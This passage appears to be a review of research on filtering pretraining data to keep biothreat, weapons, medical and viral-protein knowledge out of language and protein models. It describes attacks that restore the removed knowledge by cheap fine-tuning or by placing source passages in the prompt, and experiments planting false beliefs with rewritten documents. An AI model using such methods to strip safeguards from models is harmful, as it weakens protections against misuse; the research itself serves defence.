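O'Brien and colleagues call the filtered models tamper-resistant because they still scored below the unfiltered model after the attack, but don't expect them to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The attack needed little compute, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run 10,000. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, compared with about 15,600 processor-hours to train one model.

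The better argument is that attackers may lack suitable text. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues tested a less selective attack using the 80,000 documents with the highest classifier scores among those their filter had removed. These documents restored less knowledge per token than the WMDP papers did. An attacker who collects web pages on the subject may therefore need much more text, although the researchers think the gap would probably narrow if the attacker had everything the filter had removed.

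Later work suggests that developers can do better than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) interleaved normal pretraining on a filtered corpus with gradient ascent, using medicine as the subject to remove. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression makes the model worse at predicting the text it should still know, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

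### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use the filtered information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the question, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

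This is hard to avoid, because a filter that preserves general ability also preserves the ability to understand a scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the model can find and combine many passages that the user wouldn't understand.

Circuit breaking does help here, since it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, regardless of where the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt included the abstract. They also resisted attacks that put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt better than models with filtering alone. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model and then supply the abstract, and none of the defences withstood that combination.

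The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false information. They had Claude write two versions of the WMDP papers, one containing errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other replacing much of the content with muddled school biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the annealing phase. This seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but the false documents often raised scores on other measures.

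If the rewriting worked, the model can't have learned true facts from the false documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing made the model better at exploiting patterns in the test. They also suspect that the errors didn't form a coherent false belief, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic did implant false beliefs, so more carefully written documents might still work.

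### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues had a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They scored each document for harmfulness, deleted those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They started from a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. They describe the model only as medium-sized.

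They compared six scoring methods that needed very different amounts of compute. The one that needed the least measured how often a document mentioned names from a list, relative to its length. Another compared how well two models predicted the document. One of the two had been trained on extra harmful text, which should make it better at predicting harmful documents. The two most accurate methods relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each document with the constitution in its prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

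The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It produced harmless documents by answering MMLU questions in chemistry and biology, and a version without safety training produced harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this test, the prompted Claude had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model did the main scan. The researchers then tried adding either the prompted Claude as a second step or the list of names as a parallel check.

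The small model alone gave the best results. Adding the list of names didn't consistently improve them, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents. Adding the prompted Claude made the filter much worse, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. Each test document answers one exam question and so has a clear topic, whereas a web page may contain a relevant paragraph within otherwise harmless text. The test may also have overstated how well the prompted classifier works, because a version of the same model had written the documents. They add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, and that a model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples.

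The two-step design could have made this worse. If the second classifier reviewed only what the first had flagged, it could restore documents but not catch any that the first had missed. Suppose the first classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and the second wrongly clears a fifth of those. The combined filter then catches 0.94 × 0.8, or about 75%, and leaves about four times as many harmful documents in the corpus as the first classifier would alone. This would explain why the filter failed to reduce the model's knowledge, but not the slight increase, which may be noise.

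### Why 2.9 points is a 33% reduction

At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, so they counted only the part of the score above that level:

remaining share = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a 33% reduction. Dividing the 2.9-point drop by the full 33.7 points would give only 9%, but that would count lucky guesses as knowledge. The researchers report a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are independent standard errors, the uncertainty in the 33% reduction is about 6 percentage points either way.

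Lowering the threshold too far also weakened the model's harmless abilities. Of those that Chen and colleagues tested, chemistry and biology declined first, probably because their textbooks and papers share many terms with weapons-related text.

At the chosen threshold, none of the harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology, declined significantly. Mathematics results were noisier than the rest, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. The researchers apparently picked the threshold after seeing results for several, so the 33% figure may be a little optimistic.

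### Why the two experiments differ in size

The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered the full WMDP-Bio score by almost 13 points, more than four times the drop in Anthropic's experiment. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter couldn't have produced a 13-point drop. By the same calculation as before, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 46% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 33% for Anthropic's.

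That difference in starting points was partly deliberate. O'Brien and colleagues trained until their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they added extra scientific text to the annealing phase so the filter would have something to remove.

The measured effect of filtering also depends on the type of question. On the cloze version, the strong filter removed the whole advantage. Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions and don't mention any correction for shortcuts. If their model could have scored 28% from the look of the answers alone, then only 5.7 of its 8.7 points above chance reflected knowledge, and the filter removed about half of that.

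The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little, and they built their keyword list from papers in the collection that the test questions came from, so their filter matched the test unusually well. Chen and colleagues had to cover four kinds of weapon, had no such collection of real documents to test their classifier on, and chose a threshold that left harmless abilities intact. No experiment has measured how much each of these causes contributed.

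Both experiments are evidence that filtering can remove a capability without wrecking the model, but they are weaker evidence about the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training early to save money, and their unfiltered model scored lower than comparable open models. For example, it scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what their filter had removed.

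### Filter errors and the dual-use boundary

O'Brien and colleagues regard their filter's mistakes as "a tractable engineering problem", not an inherent limit of the method. This seems right for most of the deleted text. A better classifier would easily recognise that an article about oil prices isn't virology, and could restore millions of documents without making the model more dangerous. Rathi and Radford show that deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents further reduces the loss of harmless text.

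But a classifier's accuracy can only be measured against a definition of what to remove. Here, the definition came from WMDP, because experts had already sorted the papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to decide what to remove in practice, that dual-use knowledge creates grey areas, and that they didn't attempt to make this decision themselves.

Nurses and hospital managers need reviews of how infections spread through hospitals, but a few of the facts in such a review might also help someone with bad intentions. Two experts who both understand the review could disagree about whether to delete it. The decision depends on how much useful knowledge the developer is willing to give up for a given reduction in risk, which more computing power or a better classifier can't determine.

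So engineering can probably fix most of the errors, but the ones that remain will be in neighbouring subjects, which the tests in both experiments barely cover. A filtered model could pass either set of tests and still be of little use to a virologist.

A company that runs its own model can make this choice user by user and change it later. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use material and withholding it from everyone else. The company would still need to decide whom to trust. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone can put whatever they like in the prompt.

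### What developers disclose

Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, as of 2025 none had explained precisely what and how much they removed, what method they used, or how they checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for O'Brien and colleagues' study, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about this and attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. Anthropic's account of its experiment is more informative than most, but it omits the size of the model, the share of documents removed, and whether Anthropic uses the filter for its products.

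According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025 for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing an existing CBRN filter. It gave less detail about a much more capable model a year later. The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only a "data processing pipeline" that, among other things, reduces personal information. The card's overview attributes part of the model's better behaviour to changes in the pretraining data but doesn't explain them.

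European Union rules required a second document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In it, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 18 times as much as in the Deep Ignorance experiments, and describes the text as filtered "for quality and safety". In the form's section on removing illegal content, OpenAI lists keyword rules and classifiers among the methods it may use. The form has no section on dual-use science, most of which is legal to publish, and OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

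OpenAI may well filter such text from its newest models without describing it in these places. Developers of models trained on biological sequences have been more open about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that those of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. When GPT-6 Astra refuses to answer a question about weapons, an outsider can't tell from the published descriptions of its training data whether its weights contain the relevant knowledge.

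## Medicine: filtering single tokens, and what happens as models grow

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, because most documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text is mixed into the pages of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. By their count, only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, so at least half of the pages that were more than a tenth medical stayed in the corpus. About half of the tokens in the flagged pages weren't medical. Lowering the classifier's threshold would remove more medical text but also more non-medical text, and raising it would do the opposite, so they tried filtering individual tokens.

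### GPT-2's French

GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning a capability from scattered text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built its training set from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and removed the pages that weren't in English. They were surprised that the model could still translate a little. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. Much of it probably came from short passages in English pages, such as a politician's remark followed by its translation, or a perfumer's comment that "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum".

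GPT-2's French was poor. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing words one at a time using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, where its strong English helped. The best system at the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5, but researchers building such systems commonly used about 500 times as much French as GPT-2's training data contained.

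The same thing happens with other English corpora. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that a large English corpus can contain hundreds of millions of foreign tokens even when they make up less than 1% of it, which is about the error rate of a good language classifier. How well a model did in a language depended strongly on how much of that language was in its training data.

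### How to label a token

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the exams they planned to use as tests. The definition includes diseases, treatments, human physiology and virology but leaves out public health, psychiatry and childcare.

They then needed text with each medical token marked, which is much harder to find than medical documents. They got it from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that backdoor researchers used to break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activity for each token by combining only a few patterns, called features, from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable subject.

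The researchers used an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600, ranging from health in general to research on a single drug. They labelled tokens in two steps:

1. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features respond to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
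2. Mark a neighbouring token as well if at least one medical feature responds to it at all, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is meant to label whole phrases as medical. In "insert the catheter", for example, it should label all three words, though only the last is obviously medical.

Running a model with 9 billion weights over an entire corpus would take far too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample this way. They used 8.2 million tokens of it to train a classifier that needs much less.

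The classifier has to read in both directions because the word that settles a token's meaning may come after it, as "laptop" does in "the virus had spread to every laptop in the office". An ordinary language model reads only from left to right, so Rathi and Radford trained two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear classifier (essentially a weighted sum) to their combined internal activity. With 224 million weights in each model, it reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, and with 61 million in each it still scored 0.880. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million weights, scored 0.812, so training a small model on the right kind of text seems to matter more than size here.

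The document classifier's higher F1 score, 0.941, doesn't make it the better filter, because the score measures how well it sorts documents, and half the text in a correctly flagged document can still be harmless.

### Masking the loss or hiding the token

There are two ways to filter medical tokens once they are labelled. Training normally applies a penalty, called the loss, when a model predicts a token badly. Loss masking drops this penalty for medical tokens, so the model still reads words like "insert the catheter" as context for later text but isn't trained to predict them. Removal drops the penalty too, and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never reads it.

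Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn the surrounding text, but the model can still learn something about a masked word by using it to predict what follows. Removing the word prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using document filtering, masking, removal or no filter. They compared the models' loss on medical papers, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute *C*<sub>f</sub> reaches a certain medical loss, and an unfiltered model needs only *C*<sub>u</sub> to reach the same loss. Then:

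effective-compute slowdown = *C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>u</sub>

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Under the usual rule, developers increase training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights, and the document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

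The 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend to models smaller than any in the series, since the smallest has 61 million weights. It is therefore less reliable than the large gap between the two kinds of filtering.

Token filtering also did less damage to biology. In tests on models of 521 million weights, with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered, it gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at any given medical loss.

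Rathi and Radford admit that loss isn't an entirely fair test, because masking acts on it directly. They therefore fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, so that all of them could handle the format, and then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. Even without filtering, smaller models did too badly on the medical exams for the results to show whether filtering improves with scale.

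Glarou and Jaggi later reran the medical set-up to compare it with their own method, and their results give a better idea of how much filtering harms performance on biology. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which works even when the model is too weak to pick it. The table, calculated from their results for models with 1 billion weights, shows the average factor by which filtering lowered the probability of each token of the answer. The document filter deleted 20% of the corpus, and the token filter hid 20% of the tokens.

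| | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| Token filter | 21 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

For the same amount of text deleted, token filtering damaged knowledge of medicine far more than document filtering did, but it also damaged knowledge of biology more. On a logarithmic scale, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine with both filters. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, because a document filter would have to delete much more text to do equal damage to medicine. A filter strong enough to remove most of a subject is likely to remove some of a closely related subject too.

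Rathi and Radford also asked their chat models medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude grade the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. The wrong answers were often fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, the model with masked tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models described the temperature outside, presumably because "cold" mostly meant weather in their remaining training text. The document-filtered model kept more fragments of real medicine. For example, it correctly mentioned blood thinners when asked how to treat a clot in an artery.

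### Fine-tuning medicine back in

Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing medical knowledge by fine-tuning on medical papers. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of fine-tuning a model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model with masked tokens needed 3 times as many, and the model with removed tokens needed 13 times as many.

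By these figures, removal was almost nine times as resistant as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage, which grew from 1.26 times at 113 million weights to 2.16 times at 1 billion. Their models were smaller, and they used a different classifier and training algorithm, any of which could have affected the result. They also hid 20% of the tokens for the largest model and 15% for the smaller ones, so the last increase may not be due to size alone.

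In absolute terms, all of these attacks needed little training. Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model caught up after about 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels and 0.001% of its training text. That took about six training steps, compared with two or three for the document-filtered model, so the ratio between them is imprecise. Although filtering slowed learning from the corpus 7,000-fold, it doesn't make an attacker with good medical text do 7,000 times as much work.

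However, a model can predict medical papers well without knowing much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions at the point where they caught up at predicting papers. In the token-filtered model with 521 million weights, each token of a correct answer was still about 10 times less likely than in the unfiltered model, compared with 14 times before the attack. The fine-tuning had apparently taught the model the style of medical papers but restored only some of the facts. In a longer attack on the 1-billion-weight models, with about 16 million tokens, the token-filtered model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one. By the end it did about as badly as the model trained with gradient ascent, Glarou and Jaggi's own method. The gradient-ascent model had looked much more resistant when they measured only how well the models predicted papers.

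So the fine-tuning needed to catch up on text probably understates what an attacker needs. But Rathi and Radford also found that as models grew, fine-tuning them back to the unfiltered level took a smaller share of their training compute. This share fell for both filtered and unlearned models, and it fell faster for the unlearned ones.

### Teaching a model to refuse what it never learned

A developer who removes medical knowledge from a model would usually still want it to decline medical questions rather than give false answers, such as that social media causes botulism. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to teach to handle toxic prompts, so filtering out medical text might similarly make it harder to teach a model to decline medical questions.

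Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models on medical questions paired with one-sentence refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions and normal answers. The model trained with tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with tokens masked refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions.

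The researchers suspect that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. They tested this by trying to predict a text's subject from the internal activity of small models. Medical text was about as easy to tell from other text in the token-filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but neurology text was much harder to tell from infectious disease text. Training a token-filtered model to refuse questions about one disease and accept questions about another would therefore be difficult, though this matters little if the model can't answer either.

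If unfamiliar vocabulary triggers the refusals, they may be less reliable for questions in everyday words. The five sample questions printed in the paper all name a medical condition.

### Why the first few errors cost the most

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test how a less accurate classifier would affect filtering, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models with up to 521 million weights on the filtered data. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but once errors were common, adding more made little difference.

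A likely reason is that a model's medical ability depends on how much medical text it still trains on, with diminishing returns. Suppose a corpus has a billion medical tokens. A filter that misses 1% of them leaves 10 million, and one that misses 2% leaves 20 million, twice as many. Raising the miss rate from 40% to 41% also adds 10 million, but that is only 2.5% more.

Random flips are also a fairly easy test. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of text consistently, perhaps a branch of medicine that was rare in its training sample. The language model could then learn that branch well even if the classifier's overall error rate looked fine.

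A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. At the threshold with the best F1 score, Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They chose a lower threshold that removed 99% of them, but precision was 45%, so more than half of the deleted documents weren't medical.

Rathi and Radford expect this tradeoff to improve with scale. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medicine but only part of everything else, and a large enough model can still learn biology from what remains. In their tests, aggressive filters did bring larger models closer to being bad at medicine and good at everything else. The filters also made models of any given size worse at everything, so the method suits developers with spare compute and text.

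The labels can be fairly rough. When Claude labelled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited the label, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse filters, although the gap grew with model size. In another test, a small, weak classifier labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that labelled its data, but this didn't work for document classifiers. The token result is encouraging for subjects like weapons, where a sparse autoencoder for a small open model may have too few relevant features to label tokens well.

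Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so a developer can't save money by cleaning only the later part of the corpus.

### Does filtering really improve with scale?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical papers as they grew, but more slowly. With weapons, a developer would care less about the gap than about whether the filtered model becomes dangerous, and a large enough model might, despite a huge slowdown.

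The amount of medical text left after filtering also grows. Suppose a tenth of a corpus is medical, close to the 9.2% of tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's classifier marks at its best F1 threshold, and a filter misses 1% of the medical tokens. At the usual 20 training tokens per weight, a model with 1.8 billion weights trains on about 36 billion tokens, including 36 million medical ones that the filter missed. The largest models train on far more text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same filter would leave 10 billion medical tokens, nearly three times as many as the smaller model would have trained on with no filter.

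Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in the prompt.

Work on how models learn rare facts makes such a reversal more plausible. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. Models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while models just above it memorised most of them. The smaller the share of biographies in the mixture, the larger a model had to be to memorise most of them.

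Their explanation is that a small model can store only a limited amount of information, so it stores what improves its predictions most and leaves out rare facts until it has room to spare. Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up a fifth of the text, a model with 70 million weights had still learned almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

If leftover medical text behaves the same way, a developer could test a filter on small models, find no medical knowledge, and then see it appear in a large model trained on the same corpus. But the biographies were unconnected facts, repeated many times, and they made up at least a tenth of the text in the main experiments. Medical text that gets past a good filter is much rarer and less repetitive, and Rathi and Radford saw no sudden jump across the model sizes they tested.

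Research on quality filtering offers more indirect evidence. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large enough models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. This suggests that developers of such models may be able to skip quality filtering, but also that the models could still learn from a small amount of medical text left in the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

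Later experiments haven't settled whether the trend continues in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's rerun only went up to 1 billion weights, below the original's largest model. O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, but they filtered whole documents and tested only one model size. On this evidence, the trend holds up to 1.8 billion weights, and it would be risky to assume that it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

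Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even if the trend reversed. A model with little direct knowledge of a subject would have to reason at length to answer a dangerous question, which would give a monitoring system more text to check. This seems right for a company that runs its own model, but it doesn't help with open-weight models.

Labelling could also become harder. The models that labelled the data in this experiment were far more capable than the ones trained on it. A company training a model more capable than any it already has would have no stronger model to label the data, and it isn't clear how good the labels need to be.

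### Related text and influential text

The classifier finds text about medicine, which is not necessarily the text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford argue from their results that the two mostly overlap, but accept that the classifier may miss some influential tokens. For instance, a passage on statistics might help a model interpret clinical trials without mentioning a disease.

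Training data attribution could in principle find such tokens. In a test described in *Bergson* (2026), researchers fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the papers behind the WMDP benchmark, and estimated how much each token improved the model's answers to the biology questions. They then retrained it without the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

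So a model learns much of a subject from a minority of tokens, even in text that is nearly all on that subject. Similarly, in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), unlearning methods that targeted selected tokens removed more knowledge than methods that treated every token in a passage alike, and did less damage elsewhere. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds that perfect token labels would substantially improve this trade-off between removal and damage, but that such labels are unavailable or very expensive in practice.

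The *Bergson* test compared influential tokens with random ones, not with those a subject classifier would choose, so it doesn't show how much a classifier misses. The test was also small, since the model's original training run used more than 4,000 times as much text. A developer would have to estimate influence across all of that text to filter a pretraining corpus this way.

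## Viral proteins: a selective gap that is cheap to refill

A protein language model trains on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. It learns by predicting amino acids that the developer has hidden, much as a text model predicts words. Proteins are easier to label than medical text, which has no clear boundary with other text. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can define the forget domain by species instead of training a classifier to recognise a topic.

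In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities trained models from scratch with and without viral proteins in the training data, then tried to restore what the filter had removed. The models follow the design of ESM-2, which many biologists build on. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), Epoch AI counted 253 biology models made by fine-tuning an existing one, 58 of them from ESM-2. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its database had any documented safeguard.

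### Four filters and three tasks

The researchers compared four filters, each of which removes everything the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any organism with complex cells | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

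Filtering by species still requires some decisions. A family counts as human-infecting if any of its members infects humans, so the narrowest filter also removes some viruses that infect only animals. About four-fifths of what the widest filter removes is proteins that resemble viral ones but come from other organisms.

The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens, roughly one per amino acid. The researchers trained one model for each combination of size and filter, but skipped the two narrower filters at the largest size to save money. They then tested the models on three tasks:

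- **Masked prediction.** The model sees a protein with one amino acid hidden and has to predict it.
- **Mutation effects.** The model ranks mutations by how plausible it finds them, and the researchers compare this ranking with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins work. They used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others.
- **Long-range contacts.** A simple classifier uses the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds, even though they are far apart in the chain.

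### What the filter took away

The table shows how removing all viruses from the training data affected results on viral proteins, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. A higher loss is worse. The second measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the laboratory results and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Weights | Loss in masked prediction | Correlation for mutation effects |
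|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means the model gave the right amino acid a probability about 16% lower on average. For mutation effects, only the two largest models changed by clearly more than noise. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse in models with 150 million or more weights, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest.

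Filtering out viral proteins barely changed performance on non-viral proteins, the retain domain. The loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

The gap on viral proteins grew with scale because the unfiltered models improved faster, the same pattern Rathi and Radford found with medical text. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

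Removing the non-viral relatives as well made no detectable difference in the two smallest models but raised the largest model's loss by another 0.086. Larger models apparently learn something about viral proteins from related proteins in other organisms, which is a mild case of entanglement by inference. Most of the effect still came from a very small part of the corpus. At 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much.

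### Mostly retroviruses

The damage was also very uneven across viruses. In the model with 650 million weights, human-infecting families, excluding influenza A and the pathogens on official biosecurity control lists, accounted for 82% of the increase in loss on viral proteins. The listed pathogens accounted for about 5% and influenza A for 0.3%. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly 78% of the increase among families with enough test proteins to measure.

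This is probably because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. For influenza A, the unfiltered model had gained almost nothing from seeing viral proteins, so removing them barely affected its performance. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than other protein models. Filtering might reduce the performance of a stronger design more.

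Species labels make it easy to filter out viral proteins and keep the rest, but the filter doesn't single out the most dangerous viruses. It also doesn't separate good uses from bad ones, since the forget domain includes everything a vaccine designer would want the model to know about viral proteins.

### Selective but not durable

A filter's selectivity is how much it lowers performance in the forget domain compared with the retain domain. Its durability is how much effort it takes to restore the lost performance in the forget domain (against fine-tuning, this is tamper resistance). A developer can measure selectivity by testing the finished model, but has to attack the model to measure durability.

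Maiwald and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them further on the viral proteins they had left out, using up to 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the original training. At every size, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts in average performance on masked prediction and mutation effects, and contact prediction recovered too. For the largest model, recovering masked prediction took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 data-centre processor and cost $47 to $79. Mutation effects recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23 at the same hourly rate.

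Recovery was incomplete in some individual sets of measurements, where the correlation remained up to 0.136 below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning also made the 650-million-weight models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, and this side effect was larger than the filter's own. But when the researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered versions of the largest model the same extra training on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost equally well on both viral and non-viral proteins, with no sign of lasting harm from the filter.

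Selective filtering may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private. But open-weight models are common in biology, and an attacker with public data and $80 can remove the safeguard from them.

### Why recovery was so cheap

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models, by contrast, remained below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The difference is less striking once the two attacks are on the same scale. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token, which for the text attack gives

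6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 billion billion operations.

The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the text attack costs about $50. The text models may therefore have looked more durable partly because the attack stopped earlier. The experiment can't rule out that another $30 of training would have let them catch up, though nobody has shown that it would.

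The small size of protein models is part of why recovery is cheap. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected, because they had a bigger gap to close, even though they improved more per step. Each step also costs more in a larger model, so the cost of recovery rose steeply, from about $15 at 650 million weights to several times that at 3 billion. The researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though this extrapolates from five sizes of a single design.

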